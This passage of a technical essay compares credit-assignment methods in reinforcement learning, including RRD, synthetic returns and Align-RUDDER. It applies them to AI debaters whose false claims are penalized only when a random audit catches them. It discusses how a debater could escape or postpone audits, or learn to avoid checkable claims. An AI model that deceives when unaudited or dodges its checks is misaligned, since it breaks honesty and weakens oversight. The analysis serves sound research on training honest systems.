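where the inner sum runs over the steps of the episode. Efroni and colleagues also add a small penalty on large rewards, known as regularization, to keep the solution stable. In the table above, only one solution fits all 100 debates exactly, namely −100 for the false claim and 0 for the summary.

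The method assumes that contributions add up. This is true of the distance a robot runs, but an audit penalty is the same whether the auditor finds one falsehood or two. Suppose equal numbers of audited debates contain falsehood A, falsehood B and both, and each debate has a return of −100. The best additive fit assigns about −67 to each falsehood, so it predicts about −67 for debates with one falsehood and −133 for debates with both. A logistic model, which predicts the probability of a failed audit, handles this better because its output cannot exceed 100%, but its contributions add up in log-odds rather than in units of reward.

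The trainer also has to choose the model's input at each step. If the input for turn 5 includes the whole transcript so far, the model can assign 0 to every earlier turn and the full −100 to turn 5, and still predict every return. This is another form of the explaining-away problem from RUDDER. Giving the model only one turn at a time prevents this, but may also remove the context that shows the claim is false.

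### Two statements that always occur together

As Efroni and colleagues note, one generally cannot reconstruct the individual rewards from their sum. Many episodes can make up for this, but only if they contain different combinations of steps.

Suppose that five of 100 audited debates contain both the false claim and the confident summary, and the other 95 contain neither. Let f be the reward for the false claim and s the reward for the summary. The five failures all give the same equation:

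f + s = −100

The split could be −100 and 0, −50 and −50, or 0 and −100. It could also be −200 and +100, which would reward the summary. All of these have zero error, and more debates of the same kind would not distinguish them.

A trainer may not notice the ambiguity, because regularization always produces a single answer. With the usual penalty on the squared rewards, at a weight of 1, the fit assigns about −45 to each statement. The equal split comes from the regularization, since the data contain no evidence that the two statements are equally to blame.

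A debate with only one of the statements determines s and f. If a debate with only the summary passes its audit, or one with only the false claim fails, then s = 0 and f = −100.

Regularization slows this down. With the same weight of 1, one passing debate with the summary alone changes the fit to about −59 for the false claim and −29 for the summary, and ten such debates change it to −77 and −7. A trainer who can choose which debates to audit should therefore look for these cases, since each one helps more than another example of the usual pair.

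The repeated claim in turn 5 raises the same difficulty. If debaters always repeat their false claims, the data do not determine how much of the penalty belongs to the first statement and how much to the repetition. A model given only the text of each turn would probably penalize both.

### Fitting on random subsets of steps

The full least-squares fit has to process every step of an episode to learn from one return. This is expensive when episodes have thousands of steps. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, reduce the cost by sampling K of the T steps and scaling up their sum. Their method, RRD, minimizes the average of

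(G − (T / K) × the sum of r over the K sampled steps)²

The scaled sum is right on average but varies with the sample. Ren and colleagues prove that this variation adds a second term to the loss:

RRD loss = least-squares loss + the average over episodes of T² × Var(r) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

Var(r) is the variance of the step rewards within an episode, so the second term penalizes uneven rewards. This term is zero when K = T, which leaves the full least-squares fit. When K = 1, the model has to predict the whole return from any single step. If all episodes have the same length, the best reward for a step is then the average of G/T over the episodes containing it, which is IRCR's average divided by T instead of normalized. Increasing K from 1 to T moves the method from averaging toward the full fit.

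For example, again counting only the audit penalty, if the debater's three turns in the caught bridge debate receive 0, −100 and 0, the sum is correct and the least-squares loss is zero. But the second term is 20,000 with K = 1 and 5,000 with K = 2. An even split of −33.3 per turn also has the correct sum, and its second term is zero for every K.

Other debates limit this pull towards an even split, because true openings also occur in debates that pass their audits, where a reward of −33.3 would be a large error. With enough varied debates, the least-squares term pushes the penalty towards the false claim, while the second term pushes it back towards an even split. A preference for even rewards suits a running robot, where most steps contribute similar amounts, much better than it suits a penalty that one statement caused.

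RRD's saving in computation also matters little for debates. With three debater turns, a trainer can use all of them (K = T) and choose a regularizer separately. Sampling becomes useful if the steps are sentences or tokens.

### RRD against IRCR and RUDDER

Ren and colleagues compared the methods on MuJoCo tasks of up to 1,000 steps with the reward given at the end. They sampled 64 steps at a time, ran each method 30 times per task and used SAC to train the policy for RRD. RRD generally learned faster and ended with better policies than IRCR and RUDDER. Ren and colleagues suggest that IRCR cannot use the temporal structure of the rewards, and that RUDDER has to solve a difficult long-term prediction problem with data from the current policy.

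IRCR's original SAC settings differed from RRD's, so IRCR was also run with RRD's settings. This helped in some cases, but IRCR still did not outperform RRD overall.

Ren and colleagues also tested a version of RRD that estimates the variance term and subtracts it from the loss, leaving only the least-squares objective. It did worse than ordinary RRD in most tasks. They argue that regularization matters because there are far fewer returns than steps, which means that many reward functions fit the returns but do little to guide the policy. An audit programme has even fewer returns to learn from, so it will need some form of regularization, though not necessarily one that favours uniform rewards.

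Larger values of K generally worked better over the tested range of 1 to 128. The gains beyond 64 were marginal except on Half-Cheetah, which has the longest episodes on average because they never end early.

On four Atari games where the agent received the whole score at the end, RRD did best on three and IRCR did best on the fourth, RoadRunner. Ren and colleagues suggest that IRCR may have benefited there from not having to learn a reward model from images.

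Additive models had an advantage in all these tests because the experimenters made each delayed return by adding up rewards from individual steps. On the MuJoCo tasks, RRD's learned rewards closely followed the distance the robot moved at each step. This is good evidence that RRD can recover many small contributions, but weaker evidence that it can find one false claim responsible for a penalty of 100.

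### Steps that depend on one another

A turn's effect on an audit may depend on what came before. For example, the statement "The last inspection supports this" is harmless if the debater described the inspection correctly, and false otherwise. Several methods let the reward for a step depend on other steps.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, had already fitted an additive model in which each step's reward can depend on all earlier steps. They used a Transformer and gave it no access to later steps, because a reward that depends on later actions would invalidate their policy gradient, which credits an action only with rewards from that step onwards.

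Liu and colleagues also add the prediction error, G minus the sum of the fitted rewards, to the credit of every action. This keeps the policy gradient unbiased even if the fit is poor. It plays much the same role as Arjona-Medina and colleagues' correction term. In their experiments, training worked reasonably well with or without it, provided the fit was good.

A Transformer does not automatically account for order. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) uses one that treats an episode as an unordered collection of steps, but position information can be added for tasks where order matters. A debate trainer would need this information to distinguish a first statement from its repetition.

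Diaster, the method in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, cuts each episode in two at a random point. It trains a network to score the two parts so that their scores add up to the return. Each step's reward is the change in the opening part's score when that step is added. A second network learns to predict these changes from the current state and action alone, and removing this network made performance worse.

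Diaster can give each part any score, so it can treat two falsehoods in the same part as one failed audit. If the cut falls between them, the two parts' scores still have to be added together, and Diaster has the same difficulty as any additive model.

Diaster learned faster than IRCR and RRD on most of seven MuJoCo tasks and beat RUDDER on all seven. It worked best with one or five cuts. It performed poorly with a cut after every step, which amounts to fitting a separate reward for each step, and with no cuts, which leaves a plain predictor of the return.

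*Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025) gives each step's reward a probability distribution instead of a single value. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) also models the correlations between step rewards, using a Gaussian process, in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. A kernel function measures how similar two steps are. Ordinary least squares is the special case with no correlation between steps and no noise. Xiao and Yu report faster learning and better policies than earlier methods on several MuJoCo tasks, but the computation needed to fit the model grows with the cube of the episode's length.

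The Gaussian process does not solve the identification problem. Xiao and Yu train it by giving each step a target equal to the return minus the predicted rewards of all the other steps. Each step's target therefore differs from its prediction by the error in the predicted total, which is the same for every step. The kernel affects how much each step's prediction changes in response to that error, but any split of −100 between the false claim and the confident summary makes the error zero.

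## Synthetic returns: linking an earlier step to a later penalty

An additive model can also predict the reward at a single step from the steps before it. In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021) use such a model to find pairs of states where visiting the earlier one predicts the reward in the later one. They call this state-associative learning. The agent receives an extra reward, the synthetic return, as soon as it enters the earlier state, however long the real reward takes to arrive.

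### The loss and the extra reward

The agent stores a representation of every state it visits during an episode. At each step t, three small networks jointly predict the reward r(t), and training minimizes the squared error

(r(t) − g(s(t)) × Σ c(s(k)) − b(s(t)))²

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k.

- The baseline b is the part of the reward that the current state predicts by itself.
- The contribution c is the amount that an earlier state adds to a later reward.
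- The gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much the earlier states count at this step.

The policy then trains on the augmented reward

α × c(s(t)) + β × r(t)

where α and β are weights that the trainer chooses.

The contribution network takes only the earlier state as input, so it can score a state before the later reward arrives. Its score doesn't indicate when the contribution will matter, so that information has to come from the gate. If an agent picks up a key and later opens a door for a reward, the state where it picks up the key should get a high contribution, and the gate should open at the door.

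The baseline accounts for the part of the reward that can be predicted from the current state. Raposo and colleagues therefore interpret c as a kind of advantage, a measure of how much better or worse the earlier state makes the later reward. A state can have a positive contribution just by making a later penalty smaller.

### Experiments with delayed rewards and penalties

Raposo and colleagues added synthetic returns to IMPALA, a standard agent that learns from short stretches of experience. In their chain task, the agent moves left or right for ten steps and earns a reward of 1 at the end if it has visited a trigger state seven steps from the start. Random moves reach that state in 0.8% of episodes. The researchers also blocked temporal-difference learning from passing the final reward back to earlier steps. IMPALA could not learn the task alone but learned it reliably with synthetic returns,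 and the contribution peaked at the trigger state.

In Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch 20 falling balls, and in the delayed version it receives its whole score at the end. With synthetic returns, the agent learned to catch all 20 within 60 million steps, while IMPALA alone averaged 13 after 200 million. The contribution rose at each catch and dipped slightly at each miss. If a ball takes about seven steps to fall, 60 million steps are more than 400,000 episodes, each with an informative return. If 1% of debates were audited, it would take over 40 million debates to get that many audited ones.

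Key-to-Door adds unrelated rewards during the delay. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, collect apples worth 1 each in the second, and open a door worth 5 in the third if it has the key. IMPALA alone learned to collect the apples but not to fetch the key consistently, while IMPALA with synthetic returns learned to do both.

Two variants replace the reward at the door with penalties:

| Variant | Outcome in the last room | What the agent learned |
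|---|---|---|
| Penalty per step | −1 for each step, and 0 for opening the door, which ends the episode | To fetch the key |
| Two keys | −1 with the yellow key, −2 with the red key, −5 if the door stays shut | To fetch the yellow key |

In the first variant, the method still assigned a positive contribution to picking up the key, although the last room offered no positive reward. This is encouraging for audit penalties, but an agent that skipped the key was penalized every time, while a debater that makes a false claim escapes the penalty in 99 debates out of 100.

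### Skiing

The Atari game Skiing is a harder test. The player steers downhill through gates, and the game adds a five-second penalty for each missed gate, but only at the finish. For this game, Raposo and colleagues split the loss in two, so that the baseline predicts as much of the reward as it can and the contributions fit only the remainder. They also set β to 0, so the agent trained on synthetic returns alone.

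IMPALA with synthetic returns reached human performance on the game in under 1.5 billion steps. Agent57, the first deep reinforcement learning agent to reach that level, needed 43.5 billion in its best run. Raposo and colleagues describe this as a 25-fold gain in sample efficiency. IMPALA without synthetic returns failed to learn the game.

However, these results come from the best four of 40 runs with randomly chosen settings. Performance varied considerably between runs, even when their settings were similar. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) also describes the method as stable only within a narrow range. That is a serious drawback for a debate trainer, who would need new audits for each run as the debater's behaviour changed.

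The comparison with Agent57 is also out of date. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) presents a more stable form of Q-learning, which scored −3,697 on Skiing, against −4,203 for Agent57, with less than 0.1% of the computation. It had no special credit-assignment mechanism, although its settings, including very light discounting of later rewards, suited this game. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) passed the human baseline on all 57 Atari games, including Skiing, within 505 million frames. So synthetic returns can handle a batch of delayed penalties, but agents can do well on Skiing without synthetic returns.

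The Q-learning experiments also illustrate a danger of discounting, since an agent that discounts more heavily prefers to ski slowly to postpone the penalty. A debater that could prolong a debate would have the same incentive to postpone the audit.

### Where the contribution would go in the bridge debate

Suppose the audit is a final step after turn 6, with a reward of −100 if it finds a falsehood and 0 otherwise. The method should then learn a contribution of about −100 for turn 3 and 0 for the debater's other turns.

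The contribution network scores states, so the trainer should store the state immediately after the debater finishes turn 3. A state stored just before turn 5 would already include the opponent's attack. As with RUDDER, the representation of turn 3 must also contain information that marks the claim as false.

Later representations should not contain the same information, because explaining away could then assign the −100 to turn 5. Raposo and colleagues mostly represented each state by the current screen, without the agent's memory of earlier ones. A debate trainer could encode each turn separately, together with the source documents.

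*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result about a method that credits actions for making a later state more likely. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, as in debate transcripts, all the earlier actions appear to have contributed, and the method reduces to REINFORCE. Meulemans and colleagues recommend measuring contributions to the reward instead of to the state, as synthetic returns do.

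### What the gate would respond to

The gate's only input is the final state, which should ideally record whether an audit took place but not the verdict. The gate can then open for audited debates and close for the rest, so unaudited false claims no longer count as evidence that false claims are harmless.

If the final state included the verdict, the baseline could predict the −100 by itself, leaving none of the penalty to assign to turn 3. A baseline that reads the whole transcript could do much the same. The split loss used for Skiing would make this worse because it lets the baseline account for the penalty first.

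If the final state did not show whether an audit took place, the best prediction after a false claim would be the average penalty, −1. A gate of 1 with a contribution of −1 would give this prediction, and so would a gate of 0.01 with a contribution of −100. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the gate and the contributions poorly constrained, and they do not guarantee what c will mean.

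A trainer who knows which debates the auditors checked can avoid the problem by fitting the model only to those debates. The gate is then unnecessary, and the method becomes a least-squares return decomposition with a baseline. The main advantage of synthetic returns over return decomposition is that they can identify which later step matters, but this is of little use when the only relevant step is the audit.

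The contribution also needs rescaling, because the debater would receive it in every debate with a similar false claim, whether or not that debate is audited. Setting α to 0.01 scales the contribution from −100 to −1, the expected penalty.

The baseline shifts these numbers without changing the incentive. If 5% of audited debates fail, the baseline predicts −5. Turn 3's contribution is then −95 for the false claim and +5 for an honest statement, so the difference is still 100.

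### Sparse links, repetition and shared credit

The gate relies on the assumption that each earlier state affects the reward at only one later state. Several earlier states can still contribute to the same reward. In Catch, up to 20 catches contributed to one reward, so Pignatelli and colleagues' description of the method as crediting only a single action seems too strict.

An audit penalty meets this condition when it is the only reward in the model. Adding the reward for winning causes a problem because the false claim makes both a win and a failed audit more likely. The claim would need a positive contribution in unaudited debates and a large negative one in audited debates. The network gives it only one contribution, and the gate can shrink that contribution but cannot change its sign. The trainer should therefore leave the reward for winning out of the model.

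The method also does not account for how often the later state occurs. This does not matter if each debate has at most one audit, but if auditors checked and penalized several turns separately, the synthetic return for a false claim could leave out some of the penalties the claim caused.

Repeating the false claim causes the same problem as making two separate false claims does in other additive models. The model adds the contributions together, but the actual penalty is not additive, so the model could penalize the debater too little for making the claim once and too much for making it twice.

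When several states predict the same penalty equally well, the loss does not determine which one gets the credit, as with co-occurring statements in other additive models. Raposo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, fitting the states in order, so that each one explains only what the earlier ones could not. In the bridge debate, this would favour turn 3 over turns 4 and 5. It would also bring the method close to RUDDER, which rewards each step for the change in the prediction.

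Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, assign credit by an explicit rule instead. They replay an episode with different combinations of actions replaced by new samples from the policy, and credit each action with its average effect on the return. They prove that this preserves the optimal policy. The method needs a simulator that can restart an episode from any point. Restarting a debate is easy, but each alternative debate would need an audit or a reliable prediction of the audit's result.

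They also compared their method with RUDDER, synthetic returns and other earlier methods on small tasks. Without noise, several earlier methods did as well or better. When they added random noise to every reward, all the earlier methods got worse and their own did best. On a second task, which required a long chain of correct actions, every earlier method failed once the chain reached 15 steps. They argue that methods based on learned models, including RUDDER and synthetic returns, do not separate skill from luck. In a debate, the biggest source of luck is whether auditors check it, so the model's input has to include which debates were checked.

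### Comparison with Temporal Value Transport

*Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced Key-to-Door and an earlier way to skip over a delay, Temporal Value Transport (TVT). The agent stores its experiences in a memory and learns to retrieve useful ones. When it retrieves a memory strongly enough, TVT adds a share of the agent's current estimate of future reward to the reward at the step that produced the memory.

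TVT can also learn when every outcome is a penalty, as it did in a task where the agent faces a penalty of 1 if it picks up a red key, 10 if it picks up a blue key and 20 if it takes neither. But unnecessary retrievals can send value to the wrong steps, and on one task that needed no long-term credit assignment, the agent did slightly worse with TVT than without it.

Raposo and colleagues point out that TVT doesn't learn how much each earlier state contributed to a reward. This makes it unsuitable for delayed Catch, where each catch accounts for only part of the final score. TVT also needs the earlier and later steps to be in the same stretch of training data, which is difficult in long games but easy in a six-turn debate.

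TVT's lack of a decomposition is the greater problem for audits. A model may attend to turn 1 because the design load is relevant to the question, even though the statement there was true. If 40% of its attention at the audit went to turn 1 and 60% to turn 3, TVT would divide the predicted penalty in those proportions. Synthetic returns can at least learn from other debates that true statements about design loads do not lead to failed audits.

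### Why the best policy can change

RUDDER preserves the best policy because its redistributed rewards add up to the original return. Synthetic returns have no correction term to ensure this. If later rewards count in full, the debater maximises

α × Σ c(s(t)) + β × G

and the policy that maximises this sum may differ from the one that maximises G.

For example, suppose the debater can make a claim at turn 3 that has a 20% chance of being false. The claim wins 80% of debates, and a cautious answer wins 50%. With an expected penalty of 0.2, the claim is worth 0.6, so it is the better choice. If we add an accurate synthetic return of −0.2 and keep the original penalty, the claim is worth only 0.4, and the debater learns to give the cautious answer.

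Raposo and colleagues acknowledge this double counting but did not find it a problem in their experiments. Their discounting made distant rewards almost irrelevant to early steps, so the original reward added little to the synthetic return. In a debate, the same discounting would also weaken the reward for winning. Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*. They propose using credit as a lower limit on an action's estimated value but have not yet tested this. A lower limit can only raise an estimate, so it could not carry a penalty back to a false claim.

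The trainer could instead remove the audit penalty from G and keep only its synthetic version. This avoids double counting, but the result is correct only if the estimated contributions are correct. If the network overestimated the claim's risk and assigned the claim −0.4 instead of −0.2, the debater would again prefer the cautious answer. RUDDER's correction term would give back the excess 0.2 at the end of the debate.

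Small errors can also accumulate. If the trainer scores every sentence and harmless sentences have slightly positive contributions, the debater can increase its reward by writing more of them.

Training on synthetic returns alone, as in Skiing, removes the original objective. A debater trained only on contributions to the audit penalty would have no reason to win, and could do best by making no claims an auditor could check.

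## Align-RUDDER: finding shared events in a few transcripts

If auditors check 1% of 10,000 debates and 5% of those audits fail, the trainer has five penalized transcripts, far too few to train RUDDER's LSTM. Patil and colleagues designed Align-RUDDER for a similar shortage of examples. It replaces the LSTM with sequence alignment, a technique from biology that can work with as few as two examples. They aligned successful examples, though, and the trainer here would have to align failures.

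### Sequence alignment

Biologists align DNA or protein sequences by inserting gaps so that matching letters fall in the same column. For example, GATCA and GACA match in only their first two positions if we write one above the other. If we write the second as GA–CA, all four of its letters match. With 1 point for a match, −1 for a mismatch and 0 for a gap, this alignment scores 4.

Aligning the same protein from many species shows which parts have stayed the same, and these are often the parts the protein needs to work. Patil and colleagues apply this reasoning to games. If several good players all do the same thing at the same stage, it is probably part of the winning strategy.

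### The five steps

1. Turn each successful episode, or demonstration, into a sequence of events. Patil and colleagues cluster similar states, or similar changes between consecutive states, and treat each cluster as one type of event.
2. Build a scoring matrix. Matching an event with itself scores 1/p, where p is the event's share of all events in the demonstrations, and matching two different events scores a small negative number. An event that makes up half of all events scores 2, and one that makes up 5% scores 20. Rare events seldom match by chance, so a match between them is better evidence of a shared strategy. A trainer who knows that two events are interchangeable can give that pair a high score too.
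3. Align the demonstrations to maximize the total score. Patil and colleagues used ClustalW, a standard program in biology, and made gaps free. The program first groups similar demonstrations, so players with different strategies can have separate alignments.
4. Derive a profile, which gives each event a score in each column of the alignment. Up to a scaling factor, the score is ln(q/p), where q is the event's frequency in that column and p is its overall frequency.
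5. Reward each step of a new episode by the change in its alignment score:

r(t) = C × (S(t) − S(t − 1))

Here S(t) is the score of the best alignment between the profile and the episode up to step t. The constant C scales the rewards so that their total, averaged over the demonstrations, equals the demonstrations' average return. Like RUDDER, Align-RUDDER adds a correction term at the end of the episode, so a poor alignment does not change which policy is best.

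### Evidence from games

Patil and colleagues first compared alignment with an LSTM on a simple task where they knew the right answer. An agent moves along a line for 32 steps and receives a reward at the end if it has picked up a key and then opened a chest. These two actions are the key events. A method counts as detecting a key event if it gives that step a higher redistributed reward than the episode's average step, and the detection rate is the share of key events it detects.

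They trained both methods on 2, 5 or 10 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Averaged over the three training sizes, the detection rate was 0.96 for alignment and 0.46 for the LSTM. The difference is large, but the test is lenient. The average step receives about 3% of the total, so a method could give a key event 4%, give most of the rest to irrelevant steps and still count as detecting the event. A test on debates should also measure how much of the penalty is assigned to the false claim.

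The next two tasks were grids of four and eight rooms, in which the agent had to find a portal out of the first room and then go through a series of doors. Alignment helped mainly when there were few demonstrations. With ten or fewer, Align-RUDDER learned faster than the LSTM version of RUDDER and three other methods that use demonstrations, with p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all these differences. With 50 or more, it no longer had a significant advantage over two of the other methods, and with 100 the LSTM version had caught up on the four-room task.

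The hardest test was mining a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which requires a long series of steps such as collecting wood, making tools and smelting iron. No entrant in a 2019 competition had managed it. Patil and colleagues reduced the game to 19 types of event and aligned the ten shortest demonstrations that ended with a diamond. They used the resulting profile to divide the task into 31 sub-tasks and trained separate agents for these. Their system mined a diamond in 0.1% of attempts, compared with the roughly one in two billion expected if each sub-task had succeeded half the time.

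Ten demonstrations were enough for the alignment, but the sub-task agents also learned from the other recordings in the dataset. Patil and colleagues note that once the profile had supplied the sub-goals, they could spread the reward evenly over them. The result therefore shows that alignment can find the right events, but not that it can determine how much reward each should get.

Other methods have since done much better at the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent that obtained diamonds after learning only from recorded play. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCraft*, reported that three mid-sized language models found a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs and the strongest model in 72%, even when the models could use only what they had seen in the game. Those models had ready-made tools for actions such as mining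 a block, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 0.1%.

### Aligning failures instead of successes

The formulas still work if the trainer aligns failed debates. If every aligned transcript has a return of −100, C is negative, so each event that matches the profile receives a penalty.

Failures have less in common than successes. Nobody can mine a diamond without an iron pickaxe, so every successful player must make or find one. But a transcript can fail its audit because of a single false claim, whatever else the debater writes. Failed debates are sure to share little beyond the ordinary structure of a debate, which honest debates also have. The trainer therefore also needs transcripts that passed their audits, to see which events are more common in failures.

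*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of comparison to find the decisive mistake when a team of language-model agents fails a task. The method runs the task another 20 times, and a language model converts the logs into standard events. An event scores highly if it appears in most of the failed runs and few of the successful ones, with adjustments for how often each agent acts and repeats itself. The top-ranked event was the decisive mistake in 29% of 184 failures, compared with 14% for a random choice. GPT-4o identified the mistake directly from the logs in at most 20% of failures, even when given the correct answer to the task.

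That is a real improvement, but it still misses the mistake in most cases. Using it on debates would also take a lot of work, because each of the 20 reruns would need its own audit. Comparing the five failed debates with the 95 that passed would take less work, but the debates are about different questions, so they differ in many irrelevant ways.

The trainer must also avoid comparing failed and successful debates only at the moments they share. *My FAULT* (2026) describes this problem in GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that compares returns at states reached by several attempts. GiGPO penalizes a failed attempt at every state that a successful attempt also reached. In a debate, those states would mostly be the harmless turns.

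### Three debates aligned by hand

A debate needs a small vocabulary of events before a trainer can align it. Five would cover most of the bridge example:

| Letter | Event |
|---|---|
| N | New factual claim |
| C | Citation of a source |
| K | Concession |
| A | Attack on the other side's position |
| R | Repetition of an earlier claim |

Similar vocabularies already exist. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), a language model labels each utterance as one of six moves, including claims, challenges, concessions and retractions. The model also reads the two preceding turns, because the same sentence can be a new claim or an answer to a challenge. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) uses four actions: proposing a claim, reinforcing it, attacking the opponent's claims and rebutting an attack.

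Suppose three debates fail their audits. The first is the bridge debate, without its closing turn. In the second, a debater cites a source to support the claim that a ferry is safe, then invents a stability test. In the third, a debater concedes that a dam is old, then falsely says that engineers have reinforced it. Each debater repeats the false claim, shown here in bold, after the opponent attacks it.

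| Debate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | N | – | A | – | **N** | A | R | N |
| Ferry | N | C | A | – | **N** | A | R | – |
| Dam | N | – | A | K | **N** | A | R | – |

The alignment puts all three false claims in column 5, despite the extra citation and concession before two of them. To keep the arithmetic short, we can ignore columns 2, 4 and 8, where only one debate has an event.

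The three debates contain 18 events, including seven new claims, six attacks and three repetitions. Every event in the remaining columns has q = 1, so a new claim scores ln(18/7) = 0.94, an attack scores ln(18/6) = 1.10 and a repetition scores ln(18/3) = 1.79. The middle column below shows these scores scaled to add up to −100.

| Event | Failed debates only | Compared with passed debates |
|---|---|---|
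| Opening claim, true | −16 | 0 |
| Opponent's first attack | −19 | 0 |
| New claim, false | −16 | −67 |
| Opponent's second attack | −19 | 0 |
| Repetition | −30 | −33 |

Without a comparison, the false claim gets the same penalty as the true opening, and the repetition gets nearly twice that penalty only because repetitions are rarer than claims.

In the last column, p is how often the event occurs at the same point in debates that passed. Suppose all of those debates also have an opening claim and two attacks, but only a quarter answer the first attack with a new claim, and half contain a repetition at the end. The opening and the attacks then score ln(1) = 0, the false claim scores ln(4) and the repetition scores ln(2), so the false claim now receives two thirds of the penalty.

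This looks much better, but the size of the penalty is wrong. If a quarter of the 95 passed debates answer the attack with a new claim, about 24 honest debates match column 5, along with the five failures. A debate with a new claim at that point therefore has a 17% chance of failing its audit, compared with 5% for audited debates overall. An accurate RUDDER predictor would give the new claim a penalty of about 12.

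The profile gives a penalty of 67 for answering an attack with a new claim in all 29 debates. The correction term cancels this penalty for the 24 honest debaters, but only at the end of the debate. If the training algorithm credits each turn with only its own reward, the debater will learn not to answer attacks with new claims, even true ones. A trainer can reduce this problem by choosing C to fit the returns of all audited debates instead of only the failed ones.

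### When alignment would fail

The invented debates were easy to align because all three debaters lied at the same stage and in the same way. Real falsehoods may not follow a common pattern. In *InT* (2026), the first errors in failed reasoning attempts occurred at many points, often after a long series of correct steps. Gaps in the alignment can account for differences in position, but they don't help if one debater lies in the opening, another misquotes a source and a third denies having made an earlier claim. Grouping similar failures before aligning them doesn't help much when there are only five.

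Patil and colleagues expect the reward to stay at the end of the episode if the demonstrations share no events. That failure would be harmless, but it is unlikely in debates. Almost every debate contains claims and attacks, so the program will find something to align, and it could move the penalty from the end of the debate to harmless turns.

Patil and colleagues advise using about 20 event types. With many more, two demonstrations share so few events that a real alignment looks much like a random one. Suppose a trainer divides new claims into ten subjects, and each subject into claims with and without a source. New claims alone would then account for 20 types, and the false claims about the inspection, the stability test and the reinforcement might all get different labels and no longer match.

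Too few types can be just as bad. In the four-room task with two demonstrations, Align-RUDDER needed 985 episodes with a limit of eight types and 4,462 with a limit of five. Raising the limit from eight to 15 made no difference, presumably because the clustering never produced more than eight types. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of having too many.

The most serious problem is that all five labels describe the form of a statement, not whether it is true. "The last inspection found no corrosion" counts as a new factual claim even if the inspectors did find corrosion. Finer labels for style are unlikely to help. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) found that language models write true and false text in a consistent style, and that a leading style-based detector missed false statements that a fairly weak model produced by inverting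 true ones.

If a model could reliably label claims that contradict the source documents, it would already have found the false claim, and alignment would be unnecessary. Claims without a source are easier to label, and alignment might show that they are common in failed debates. The debater would then learn to avoid claims without a source, including true ones, but would not be penalized for a false claim with a misleading citation.

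## Training the return predictor when audits are rare

Suppose the debaters complete 100,000 debates and auditors check 1% of them, or about 1,000. If 5% of debates contain a falsehood that an audit can find, about 50 of the audited debates will fail. The predictor can learn about falsehoods only by comparing these 50 transcripts with the 950 that passed.

### What 50 failures can teach

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that this is hard because, when labels cover only whole trajectories, the only evidence that a step was wrong is a difference in outcomes. Suppose 20 of the audited debates contain an unsupported claim about an inspection, and 13 of those 20 fail. The estimated chance of failure is 65%, the same as at turn 3 in the favourable case for RUDDER, but its standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the true chance could plausibly be 45% or 85%. Many other kinds of claim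 will appear in only one or two audited debates.

In their Atari experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues did not use the predictor until they had stored at least 32 samples, not all with the same return. Auditors would need about 3,200 debates to collect 32 samples, and there is a 19% chance that none of the 32 would fail. One or two failures would satisfy the rule but give the predictor little to learn from, so a minimum number of failures makes more sense for audits.

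RUDDER's replay buffer showed the predictor surprising episodes more often. Doing the same with failures makes them easier to learn but inflates the predicted chance of failure. If 5% of debates fail but half the training examples are failures, a debate with a 5% chance of failing gets a prediction of 50%. The trainer has to correct this afterwards, here by dividing the predicted odds by 19.

### Audited transcripts or all of them

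The trainer could fit the predictor to all 100,000 transcripts and label every unaudited debate with a penalty of zero. These labels would match the penalties the debaters received, but of the roughly 5,000 debates with a falsehood, 50 would be labeled −100 and 4,950 would be labeled 0. The predictor would have to average out the randomness of the audits, even though the trainer already knows the audit probability.

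It is better to fit the predictor only to audited transcripts and multiply its predictions by 0.01, which gives the same expected penalty with less noise than fitting it to all transcripts. About 2,000 debates contain an inspection claim, and 20 of them are audited. The standard error is 16% of the estimated penalty using only the audited debates and 28% using all 2,000, so the trainer would need almost three times as many debates to get the same precision with the second method. The difference is larger for claims that always fail an audit.

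*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more general reason. It proves that a model which learns to predict outcomes must also learn about individual steps, if the outcome depends closely on whether those steps are correct. Audited verdicts meet this condition, but labels that are zero for 99% of falsehoods do not. The result also weakens if the model can predict the outcome from a shortcut. For example, if debates about bridges fail more often than others, the predictor can learn to recognise the topic instead of the false claim.

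Auditors choose debates at random, so the 1,000 audited transcripts are a fair sample of the 100,000, and leaving out the unaudited debates introduces no bias. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) combines randomized trials of language models with logs in which the choice of model was not random. It likewise treats a fit to the randomized outcomes alone as the unbiased baseline.

### A use for the unaudited transcripts

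The other 99,000 transcripts can still help train the predictor. In one approach, *The Partial Testimony of Logs* learns a representation from the non-randomized data, then fits the reward model on that representation using only the randomized outcomes. Similarly, a debate trainer could first train a network to predict the judge's decision, which is available for every debate, and then use the 1,000 verdicts to fit the failure predictor on the network's representation.

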